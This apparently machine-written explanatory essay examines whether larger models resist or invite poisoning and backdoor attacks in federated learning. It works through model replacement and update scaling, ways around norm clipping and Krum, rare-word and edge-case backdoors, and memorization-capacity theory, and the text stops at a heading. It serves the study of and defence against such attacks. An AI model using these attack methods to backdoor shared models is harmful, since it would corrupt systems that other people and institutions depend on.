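# Model capacity and poisoning in federated learning: does a larger model resist or invite attack?

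## What do federated learning, poisoning and model capacity mean?

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions who hold it. Each *client*, such as a phone, hospital or bank, downloads the current model from a central *server* and trains it on its own records. It sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines the changes from many clients into a new model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). According to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses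 it to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to rate small firms' credit.

Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly, so an attacker who controls a client can send back any numbers. Researchers call this *poisoning*. Whether a larger model makes poisoning easier or harder depends on the attacker's goal and on what "larger" means.

### One round of federated averaging

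At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$. It picks some clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ runs a few passes of gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that lower the model's error) over its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with a slightly different model. The difference between that model and $w_t$ is the client's *update*, $\Delta_k$. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

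$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. Some systems also multiply the sum by a server learning rate, which is 1 in this formula.

Every client in a round begins from the same $w_t$ because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues got this result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When both networks had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

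Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and one parameter of the model is currently 0.50. Nine clients return the updates −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. These updates differ because the clients' data differ (known as *heterogeneity*), and here they happen to sum to zero. The tenth client returns 0.02. The ten updates average 0.002, so the parameter moves to 0.502.

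### Replacing the average, and clipping the replacement

Suppose an attacker controls the tenth client and has trained a model in which this parameter is 0.90. An honest update would be +0.40. Averaging would then raise the shared parameter by only 0.04, to 0.54, and later honest rounds would gradually undo even that. So the attacker multiplies the update by ten and sends +4.00. The server divides by ten as usual, and the parameter becomes 0.90. Doing this for every parameter at once replaces the shared model with the attacker's.

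*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) named this *model replacement*. The multiplier has to cancel the amount by which the server's formula scales down a single update. In the paper's image experiment, the server picked 10 clients a round but divided the sum of their updates by 100, the total number of clients, so the attacker had to multiply by 100. When clients hold unequal amounts of data, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives the factor as the round's total number of examples divided by the attacker's number of examples.

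The worked example gave an exact result because the nine honest updates cancelled out. In practice they cancel only roughly, and mostly late in training, when each update mainly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. Early in training, the honest updates all point in the same direction and overwrite the attacker's changes. Subject to that limit, the attack needs very few malicious clients. In an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters, a single malicious client selected in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the hidden behaviour to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious ones were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the attacker's sentences.

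The obvious defense is *norm clipping*, in which the server measures the length (norm) of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a limit $M$.

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

With one parameter, an update's length is its absolute value. If $M$ is 0.05, the nine honest updates stay the same, while the attacker's shrinks from 4.00 to 0.05 and the average becomes 0.005. The attacker would need about eighty consecutive rounds to reach 0.90, even if the honest clients did nothing to counteract the attack.

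Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping, which limits the length of each client's update. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients a round and one attacker in every round. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, while a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise. They warned that their attacker might not have used the best method for getting around a limit. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested clipping on text and found that it lowered the attacker's accuracy but did not eliminate it. With a limit of 10, that accuracy was still between 60% and 70% on three tasks built from Reddit comments.

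### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker wants

In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the client's training examples, for instance by relabelling them, and the client's unmodified software trains on them. In *model poisoning*, the attacker writes the update directly, as in model replacement. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, rank attackers by what they can do. The weakest fixes bad data before training begins. A stronger one reads the model each round and chooses new bad data in response. The strongest sends an arbitrary vector as its update. Each can do everything the weaker ones can, since a client that can send any update can also send the one that bad data would have produced. Pillutla and colleagues reserve "Byzantine" for clients that also break the aggregation protocol, but most of the literature uses the word for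 any client that sends arbitrary updates.

Attacks also differ in their goal. *Untargeted poisoning* is meant to make the model worse at everything. A crude version reverses the sign of the update, which moves the model away from good solutions. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds while still recognising other cars, and made a word predictor finish particular sentences with a chosen brand name. Wang and colleagues targeted rare but ordinary-looking inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which their model learned to label as trucks. Honest updates rarely correct this kind of error because few honest clients have such pictures.

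This distinction matters to the question of model size because a backdoored model has to learn two tasks at once, its normal one and the attacker's. An attacker who only wants to make the model perform badly doesn't need it to have any particular capacity.

Researchers measure untargeted poisoning by comparing *main-task accuracy*, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, with and without the attack. For a backdoor, they report main-task accuracy and the *attack success rate*, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A backdoor's *durability* is the number of honest rounds it survives after the attacker stops.

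Attack success rates need careful reading. A tenth of the images in the CIFAR-10 collection are birds, so when Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to images to make the classifier output "bird", a 10% success rate meant that the attack had failed completely. Their figures for green cars come from only three held-out photographs, rotated and cropped into 1,000 variants, which is little data for a percentage. How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on its trigger and on when it is planted. Even one of their weaker word backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds, but those they planted very early in training faded quickly.

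### Rules other than the plain average

Clipping limits each client's update before averaging, while other defences replace the average altogether. One reason to do so is a result that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, one malicious client that knows the other updates can force the result to be any vector it likes. The proof generalises the arithmetic of the ten-client example. The attacker subtracts everyone else's contribution from the desired result and divides by its own weight.

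*Robust aggregation* means combining updates by a rule that limits how far a minority of malicious clients can move the result. Four such rules recur in the literature, and the ten updates above (nine honest ones and the attacker's 4.00) show what each does.

The **coordinate-wise median** is the middle value of the clients' updates, computed separately for each parameter. With ten values, it is the average of the middle two, here 0.00 and 0.01, so the result is 0.005.

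The **coordinate-wise trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter. It discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end removes 4.00 and −0.03 and leaves an average of about 0.004. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) formally defined this rule and the median, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses nearly the same definitions.

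The **geometric median** treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median. It tolerates malicious clients as long as they carry less than half the total weight.

**Krum** returns a single client's update unchanged. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is now the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server wants to tolerate. It then picks the update with the lowest total. With ten clients and $f=1$, each update has seven neighbours, and Krum picks 0.00. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so ten clients can include at most three malicious ones. Later papers vary the neighbour count slightly. For example, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the $f$ furthest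 vectors, while the original discards $f+1$.

All four rules easily resist the 4.00, but an example with a single parameter makes them look more effective than they are. Real updates have millions of coordinates, and an attacker can spread small deviations across them that each look unremarkable.

Many deployments use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result of the updates, but Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need to see each update individually. Pillutla and colleagues work within this limit by approximating the geometric median through repeated secure averages, which requires about three times as much communication.

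The other complication is that these rules are meant to keep training on course, which a backdoor attacker has no need to disrupt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum helped their attack. Honest updates vary widely, so Krum has a good chance of picking a backdoored model that is close to the current one, which then becomes the new global model without being averaged with honest updates. They also found that median-based aggregation cut the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attack, because it discards unusual contributions from honest clients along with malicious ones.

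### What "capacity" means

*Model capacity* is the range of functions a model can represent. Researchers usually approximate it by width (units per layer), depth (number of layers) or parameter count.

One of the networks in McMahan and colleagues' original experiments reads a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, passes it through two hidden layers of 200 units each, and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. The first hidden layer has 157,000 parameters, the second has 40,200 and the output layer has 2,010, for a total of 199,210. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to 400 units would raise the total to 478,410, while adding a third hidden layer of 200 units would raise it only to 239,410. "A bigger model" can therefore mean a wider model or a deeper one, and there is no reason to expect both changes to have the same effect on an attacker.

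A more direct test of capacity is how much a network can memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks as usual. The labels followed no pattern, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. A small Inception network (a design for image recognition) with about 1.65 million parameters memorised them all, and scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For the 60,000 training images of the digit collection, that is 120,784 parameters, well under the 199,210 of the example network. However, the proof uses a network of a different shape and does not show that training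 would find the solution.

So even modest networks have more capacity than they need, but the stand-ins for capacity don't capture how a network uses it. In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters, slightly more than Inception, also fitted the true training labels perfectly. Without any added regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), it reached only about 52% accuracy on new images, compared with about 86% for Inception. Training matters as well as size. The image network AlexNet could memorise the random labels under ordinary training, but not once the experimenters added a penalty on large parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these results that deep networks generalise well even though they do not have a simple model class "even in the effective sense". Extra parameters often seem to help. *What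 Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) starts from the observation that over-parameterised networks generalise better in real applications, despite being able to fit almost any labels.

For poisoning, three quantities that all pass under the name of "size" need to stay apart, and the digit network shows how they differ.

- **Total capacity** is everything the network could represent with its 199,210 parameters, if training were free to set them in any way.
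- **Spare capacity** is the ability to fit further behaviour while still reading digits as well as before. It is not a block of idle parameters that someone could count. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks fitted the true and the false ones alike, but errors on new images rose steadily with the share of false labels. Memorising arbitrary facts is possible long after it has stopped being free.
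- **Update dimension**, written $d$ from here on, is the number of parameters that a client's update may change. Normally it equals the parameter count. But suppose the server freezes everything except the output layer. The network still computes with all 199,210 numbers, while a client, honest or malicious, can now move the model in only 2,010 directions.

Honest clients may also change far fewer of the $d$ parameters than the server allows. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, 94% of the 10 million parameters encoded individual words, and a client changed only those for words in its own text. If the attacker's sentence was rare, almost no other client changed the relevant parameters afterwards, and the backdoor remained.

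### Room for a second task, or nowhere to hide?

One intuition is that large models are easier to attack. A network with ample spare capacity can learn a hidden task alongside the main one, so the backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy and goes unnoticed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested this in their conclusion, and Wang and colleagues remarked that backdoors "seem to be unavoidable in high capacity models". Sun and colleagues found a result consistent with this intuition. With the network held fixed, the attack became harder as the backdoor had to cover the handwriting of more people, from 10 up to 50. But they also gave another possible explanation, which is that honest clients held correctly labelled copies of the same digits, so targeting more digits also brought more correction from those clients' updates. They listed the effect of model capacity as an open question.

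The opposite intuition is that a large model fits the honest data so well that it leaves an attacker little to exploit. Once the model suits nearly every client, honest updates become short. A long malicious update then stands out and the server can clip it hard, while averaging dilutes a short one.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the server clipping or checking updates. Under plain averaging, small honest updates help model replacement succeed because they add little to the sum that could offset the attacker's update.

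## Are backdoors easier to plant, and slower to fade, in larger models?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that spare capacity helps an attacker plant a backdoor, but they did not test this. Two years later, Wang and colleagues attacked the same kind of network at several widths and found that the wider ones were easier to backdoor. Their test takes up one paragraph and one figure of *Attack of the Tails*, a paper mostly about a new kind of target.

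### Edge-case backdoors

An edge-case backdoor works on inputs that are natural but rare. Wang and colleagues define the targets by probability. A set of labelled examples is a *p-edge-case set* if every input $x$ in it satisfies

$$P(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ above zero, where $P$ is the distribution of inputs that the model normally meets. The labels can be anything the attacker likes. The definition leaves out $p=0$ because a defender can more easily detect inputs that never occur naturally.

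One set of unusual inputs consists of the Southwest Airlines planes that the model learned to classify as trucks. Another consists of handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, which the attacker labels as ones. A third consists of positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the attacker labels as negative. To check that the church-record digits were unusual, the researchers passed ordinary digits through a trained classifier, fitted a statistical model to its last-layer outputs, and used that model to score both sets of digits. The church-record digits were far less probable under the fitted model.

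The NeurIPS conference accepted Wang and colleagues' paper, but one reviewer was not convinced by this check. The reviewer pointed out that almost any images from outside the digit collection would probably score as unlikely too, and said the construction seemed "loosely defined". The complaint is fair, since the definition doesn't fix how small $p$ must be. But it barely affects the comparison of model sizes, because the same examples were used for every size.

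The attack in that comparison was fairly weak, because the attacker only poisoned data, mixing ordinary and mislabelled examples, and kept the same training settings as everyone else. On images, Krum and Multi-Krum (a variant that averages several of the updates Krum ranks best) mostly blocked the attack, because training on the mislabelled ones produced an unusually long update. The attack got past norm clipping and the geometric median by adding a little of the backdoor each time the attacker took part. An attacker who could also control the training procedure, and so keep the update short, got past every defence Wang and colleagues tried.

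Although Krum succeeded, it also excluded honest clients with rare data. When the researchers gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest clients, Krum never selected any of those clients' updates. Because Krum measures only the distance between updates, it has difficulty distinguishing rare honest data from rare malicious data.

### The same network at several widths

The image experiment used VGG-9, a plain stack of eight convolutional layers and one output layer. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 200 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and started from a model with 77.68% accuracy. The attacker joined one round in ten. Its mislabelled training set held 784 images, made by rotating 196 photographs of Southwest planes. The researchers measured the attack's success on rotated copies of 49 other photographs.

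The text experiment used an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to classify tweets as positive or negative. The 389,600 tweets were split among 1,948 clients, about 200 each. Each round again used 10 clients, with an attacker in every tenth round. The model's starting accuracy was 75%. The backdoor used 200 training tweets and 120 test tweets about Lanthimos.

The researchers changed the size of the image network by halving or doubling the width of its convolutional layers. For the LSTM, they set both the length of its word vectors and the size of its internal state to 25, 50, 100 or 200. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes they list, assuming the width factor applies to every convolutional layer.

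| Network | Width | Parameters | Planting the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-9 (images) | half | 2.3 million | harder |
| VGG-9 (images) | standard | 9.2 million | baseline |
| VGG-9 (images) | double | 36.9 million | easier |
| LSTM (tweets) | 25 | 3.4 million | harder |
| LSTM (tweets) | 50 | 6.8 million | harder |
| LSTM (tweets) | 100 | 13.7 million | easy |
| LSTM (tweets) | 200 | 27.7 million | easy |

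Wang and colleagues plotted and described these results without stating a success rate for each size. They also noted that shrinking the model to resist backdoors lowered its main-task accuracy.

The two experiments agree, but the reason is less clear. The small networks may have had no room for the second task, but I doubt that storage alone explains the result for the image network. Even the thin VGG-9 has more parameters than the 1.65-million-parameter network that memorised 50,000 random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

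The attacker needed only 784 images, all with the same label. The memorising network also had a different design and trained until it had fitted everything, whereas the attacker made two passes over its data once every ten rounds, and its update was then averaged with nine others. Under that schedule, a more likely explanation is that the wider network learned the extra behaviour faster or lost it more slowly.

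The LSTM's parameter count is also misleading, because nearly all of its parameters are word vectors, one for each of 135,071 words. Going from width 25 to width 200 multiplies the total by about 8, but it multiplies the recurrent part, which combines the words into a judgement, by about 62 (from roughly 10,400 parameters to 643,000). The vectors for rare words also give the attacker parameters that hardly any honest client ever corrects, as they did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. If the vocabulary includes the name Lanthimos, its vector has 25 such parameters in the smallest model and 200 in the largest. The larger LSTM may have been easier to backdoor because it had more of these rarely corrected parameters, whatever its total capacity, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of total capacity.

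### A similar result without federated learning

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found an effect in the same direction when one party trains a model on a single pool of data. They trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on 3 million captioned images from the internet. The attacker adds images that contain a small checkerboard patch and pairs them with captions describing an unrelated object, so the model learns to associate the patch with that object. Poisoning 300 images, or 0.01% of the data, gave a 50% attack success rate.

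Measuring success rates this way took almost 10,000 GPU-hours, so the size comparison uses a measure that needs less computation, the *backdoor z-score*. It measures how much more similar the model's internal representations are for two patched images than for two ordinary ones, relative to the normal spread. A score near zero means the patch had no effect. In one backdoored model, the average similarity was about 0.1 for ordinary pairs and 0.78 for patched pairs, for a score of roughly 5.

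Eight models were trained at each setting. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, its scores varied widely, from 0.3 to 5.4. With 30 million, every score fell between 5.1 and 5.9.

When the attack worked on the 5-million-parameter model, it could work about as well as on the large one. Extra size mainly made the attack reliable. That still helps an attacker, who usually gets one attempt and can't retrain the model eight times.

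It is unclear how much of this carries over to federated learning. In Carlini and Terzis's setting, the poisoned images stay in the training data for all 30 passes, so the experiment can show that larger models learn a backdoor more readily, but not that they keep it longer. Dilution also works differently. With 300 poisoned images, the attack did equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. In contrast, a federated server that averages updates from ten equally weighted clients divides a malicious update by ten, however many poisoned examples produced it.

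The larger CLIP models were also more accurate, which may partly explain the result. A 1-million-parameter model may have matched images to captions too poorly to learn to associate a caption with a patch.

Both size experiments are also old, and their largest networks have fewer than 40 million parameters. They compare small models with very small ones.

### Architecture can matter more than size

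In a more recent comparison, the larger model was safer. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack against networks with different designs in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their trigger is a faint "fractal" pattern that repeats at several scales across the image. They argue that networks with many parallel paths from input to output preserve such a pattern, while a plain stack of layers tends to weaken it.

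To measure this they define a structural response score, SRS, which adds up how strongly each layer reacts to a small change in the input, with a weight for each layer. Their compatibility coefficient then compares a network's response to the fractal pattern with its response to an ordinary fixed trigger:

$$\mathrm{SCC}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{SRS}(f, \delta_{\text{fractal}})}{\mathrm{SRS}(f, \delta_{\text{static}})}$$

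Here $f$ is the network and each $\delta$ is a trigger. A value above 1 means the network reacts more to the fractal pattern.

The experiments used 100 clients, 10 in each round, with plain averaging and a poisoning ratio of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the attack did best on ResNet-18, whose skip connections let signals bypass layers, and on DenseNet-121, where each layer passes its output to many later ones. It did much worse on VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and on ViT-Base, a transformer that compares all parts of an image with one another. Its success rate on ViT-Base was 76.0%.

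In their standard versions, DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters, ResNet-18 about 11 million and ViT-Base about 86 million. The largest model was not the easiest target, but the protection was modest, since a 76% success rate with ten classes is still a working backdoor.

There are reasons to treat this result with caution. The researchers designed the trigger for networks with many paths, so it may work less well elsewhere because it suits those networks poorly, and a different trigger might work better on ViT-Base. Their SRS also gives higher weights to layers with residual or dense connections, which builds some of the expected answer into the score, although taking a ratio removes part of that effect. The networks also differ in more than their paths. Standard ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, while the original VGG-16 does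 not.

Wang, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, and concluded that structure remains dominant as model scale increases. But this experiment changed the dataset and the image size, and replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50. It did not compare small and large versions of one design on the same task, so it provides little evidence about scale. The paper does establish the narrower point that a comparison between two different architectures can't substitute for a comparison between two sizes.

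### Why backdoors fade

Once the attacker stops, honest training can remove a backdoor in two ways. The more direct is correction, which happens when honest clients hold the same kind of input with the right label. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving some of the attacker's edge-case examples to honest clients and labelling them correctly. The attack weakened on all five of their tasks, and they attributed this to honest training "erasing" the backdoor.

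The backdoor was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples, which surprised one of the reviewers. The way the examples were distributed may explain this. The honest half was split among about 2% of clients, or roughly four of the 200 in the image task. Each client takes part in about one round in twenty, so over ten rounds those four make about two appearances in total, each with a quarter of the honest half. The attacker appears once in those ten rounds with its entire half, so the wrong labels get about twice the exposure of the right ones.

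Clients with no pictures of Southwest planes can also weaken the backdoor incidentally, because training on their own data changes the parameters it relies on. The damage depends on how much the parameters changed by honest training overlap with those that carry the backdoor. The rare-word backdoors in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor lasted because there was almost no overlap.

*Neurotoxin* (2022), by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, turned that observation into an attack. The malicious client puts its backdoor in the parameters that honest updates change least. The researchers reported that this could double the durability of existing backdoors.

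A larger model may have more parameters that honest updates barely change, and where a backdoor can therefore last, if honest training concentrates on a small part of the model. If honest updates spread across the whole of a wider network, the attacker gains no such parameters. A backdoor's durability therefore depends on how honest updates are distributed, which can't be inferred from the parameter count.

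When a large model fits its data well, honest clients send small updates. These help a server that clips updates, but they also disturb an existing backdoor less. Such a model could therefore make a backdoor harder to plant but slower to fade once planted.

None of the size or architecture comparisons above directly tests whether backdoors fade more slowly in larger models. A direct test would plant equally strong backdoors in a small and a large model, stop the attack, and count the rounds until each backdoor fades. Wang, Shen and colleagues report an "attack retention rate", but it measures how much of the attack's success remains when the server turns on a defence, not how well a backdoor survives honest rounds.

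The repeated attacks in the width experiment make it especially hard to tell planting from fading. Suppose that each attack adds an amount $a$ to a backdoor's strength and that each honest round leaves a fraction $q$ of what was there. With nine honest rounds between attacks, the strength just after an attack settles at

$$b = \frac{a}{1-q^9}$$

This is about $1.6a$ if $q$ is 0.90 and about $6.0a$ if $q$ is 0.98. The backdoor that fades more slowly therefore becomes nearly four times as strong, even though each attack adds the same amount. It would reach the same peak if it faded at the original rate but each attack added nearly four times as much. Real backdoors may not follow such a simple rule, but "easier to insert" under a recurring attack could still mean either that each attack adds more or that the backdoor fades more slowly.

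### What could reverse the result

Some weaknesses of the width experiment limit how widely its result applies, but they don't cast doubt on the direction of the effect. The experiment covers two or three widths of one image network and four of one text network, and it doesn't vary depth. It also doesn't rule out a reversal at larger sizes. The test sets are small, and with 49 distinct plane photographs, each photograph accounts for about two percentage points.

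A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues give one starting accuracy for each task and none for the individual widths. The thin networks ended up less accurate, and they may have started that way. Honest updates overwrite a backdoor most strongly early in training, so if the thin networks started further from convergence than the wide ones, that alone could have made them harder to attack.

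Comparing wide and thin networks at equal accuracy wouldn't fully settle the question. An experimenter would have to stop training the wide network earlier, while its honest updates were still large, and that might make it the harder one to backdoor. A fair comparison would need to report results both at equal accuracy and at equal closeness to convergence.

The learning rate is a similar problem. A training step of a given size usually changes a wide network's output more than a narrow one's, because more parameters contribute to the change. If every width used the same learning rate, the wide networks may have learned the backdoor faster for that reason. Their honest clients would also have learned faster, so the net effect could go either way.

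Clipping is the factor most likely to reverse the ranking in a deployed system. Wang and colleagues mention no defence in the width experiment. In their separate tests of clipping they used one limit per task, 2 for the images and 1.5 for the tweets, chosen with a single model size in view. An update's length depends on how many parameters it changes. If each of $d$ parameters moves by a typical amount $s$, the length is

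$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = s\sqrt{d}$$

The double-width VGG-9 has about 16 times as many parameters as the half-width one, so with the same $s$ its updates would be about 4 times as long. If updates were limited to length 2, an update of that length in the thin network would be unchanged, while the corresponding update in the wide network would be cut from 8 to 2. The wide network could well look more resistant under this limit, but honest training would slow down along with the attack. Raising the limit to 8 would let honest updates through in full, but it would also let the attacker send updates four times as long. Training may change each parameter less in a wide network, which would shrink the gap, so an experimenter would have to measure honest update lengths at every width before choosing the limits.

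## Why does spare capacity make a backdoor possible?

A backdoored model has to match an honest one on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor can exist only if those inputs leave part of the model's behaviour undetermined. Two theoretical papers work out when that happens, and they partly support the idea that spare capacity makes a backdoor possible. However, it is easier to prove that a backdoor exists than that a malicious client can plant it.

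### A weight that ordinary data leave free

Take a classifier that reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. In the clean data $x_2$ is always zero, so a classifier with weights (1, −5) scores every clean input the same as one with weights (1, 0), and testing on clean data cannot distinguish them.

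Suppose the attacker's trigger adds 1 to the second number, which turns the point (2, 0) into (2, 1). With the weights (1, 0), the score stays at 2 and the answer is still "yes". With the weights (1, −5), the score falls to 2 − 5 = −3 and the answer becomes "no". The same trigger flips every "yes" point whose first number is below 5. Flipping points with larger first numbers would take a more negative second weight.

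An attacker who can only poison data gets the same result by adding triggered points with the label "no" to the training set. A learner that fits every training example then has to make the second weight strongly negative, and its accuracy on clean data doesn't fall.

This depends on the clean data lying on a line. If the data evenly filled a disc around the origin instead, the two sets of weights would disagree on about 44% of the points, and a simple accuracy test would expose the backdoor, even though the classifier would still have two weights.

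### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a quantity they call *memorization capacity*. They consider a single learner that holds all the training data and sorts inputs into two classes. The learner picks a function with the lowest training error from a class $H$ that includes the true classifier $h^*$. The attacker adds mislabelled examples with a trigger that doesn't change the input's true label.

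Take $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and give each set a label $b_i$, either +1 or −1. The class can memorise these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for every possible choice of labels, it contains a function $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. The sets must have zero probability under $D$, because one of the two labels would otherwise be wrong on inputs that actually occur.

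This is a formal version of spare capacity, since it counts only what a model can add while still getting the main task right.

In the two-number example, the triggered "yes" points form one such set. The weights (1, 0) label them "yes", and the weights (1, −5) label them "no" as long as no first number exceeds 5, so the capacity is at least 1. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier with $d$ weights has a capacity of at least $d - s$ when the clean data occupy only $s$ dimensions. With 100 weights and data in 10 dimensions, the capacity is at least 90.

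Their main theorem is that a backdoor attack exists whenever the memorization capacity is at least 1, where the capacity counts only sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. They prove the converse too: if the capacity is zero, the attack is impossible.

The converse rules out only backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact, and an attacker may accept a small loss. For example, photographs of Southwest planes occasionally appear among ordinary inputs, so a model that labels them all as trucks is slightly less accurate. The theorem doesn't exclude this backdoor, and few server operators would notice the drop in accuracy.

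### Why a richer class may still have none to spare

The *VC dimension*, the standard measure of how rich a class of functions is, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity can never exceed it, because if you pick one point from each memorized set, the class can label those points in every possible way.

Manoj and Blum's examples show how far apart VC dimension and memorization capacity can be. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension equal to their number of weights. If all the clean data sit at a single point, the memorization capacity can be just as high. If the clean data fill a solid region with no dents or holes, the capacity is zero, however many weights the classifier has, because any other boundary would cut through the data and relabel some of them, as in the disc. The proof excludes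 points exactly on the true boundary.

A flexible enough class of classifiers can still have spare capacity when the data cover every region of the input space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each classifier may switch between "yes" and "no" up to ten times across that range. If the correct labels switch twice, eight switches are left over. Changing the label of a single point inside an interval takes two, so the learner can memorise at least four extra points. This example is artificial, because a trigger would have to map many inputs onto exactly the same point.

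For neural networks, the theorem gives limited support to the view that larger models invite backdoors. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting its extra connections to zero, so with the same data and triggers its memorization capacity is at least as high. But the theorem requires a capacity of only 1. If the thin and wide networks in Wang and colleagues' experiment both reached that threshold, the theorem implies that a backdoor existed in both and can't explain why one was harder to attack.

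The theorem also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack, up to a constant factor:

$$m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC}(H) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data doesn't appear, which fits Carlini and Terzis's finding that 300 poisoned images worked equally well in a small and a large dataset.

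The guarantee requires more poisoned examples when the VC dimension is higher, because a very flexible learner might fit each one separately without learning that they share the trigger. That many examples are enough for the attack, but fewer may also be enough, so the guarantee doesn't prove that attacking a larger model takes more examples. It is also of little use for understanding deep networks because, as Manoj and Blum point out, arguments from VC dimension can't explain how those networks generalise to new data.

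### Large weights and random triggers

Limiting the size of the weights can prevent the model from fitting the backdoor, even without removing parameters. Suppose every clean point in the two-number example has a first number of at least 2 in absolute value, and the learner must give each training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The weights (0.5, 0) achieve this on the clean data. To fit the poisoned point (2, 1) as well, the second weight has to be −2 or lower, which makes the weight vector at least four times as long as the clean solution. A learner that limits its weight vector to length 0.5 therefore can't fit both the clean data and the poisoned point.

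Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for triggers no longer than the distance between the clean data and the boundary. With enough poisoned examples, a learner with limited capacity always has some training error. This error is a sign of poisoning but doesn't remove it, and in practice ordinary noise causes some error too. The right capacity limit also depends on the clean data, which the learner may not be able to separate from the poisoned data.

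Extra dimensions can help the attacker more directly, by making a suitable trigger easier to find. On average, a random direction in $d$ dimensions has a fraction $s/d$ of its squared length inside the $s$ dimensions that the data use. If the data use 10 dimensions, that fraction is one half when $d$ is 20 but only 1% when $d$ is 1,000. In a large enough space, a random trigger therefore barely disturbs the features that matter for the true answer. Manoj and Blum prove that in such a space a random trigger works with high probability, even if the attacker doesn't know which dimensions the data use. In their linear setting, however, a larger model has more input coordinates, whereas widening a neural network adds internal features without changing the input.

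### Turning adversarial examples into backdoors

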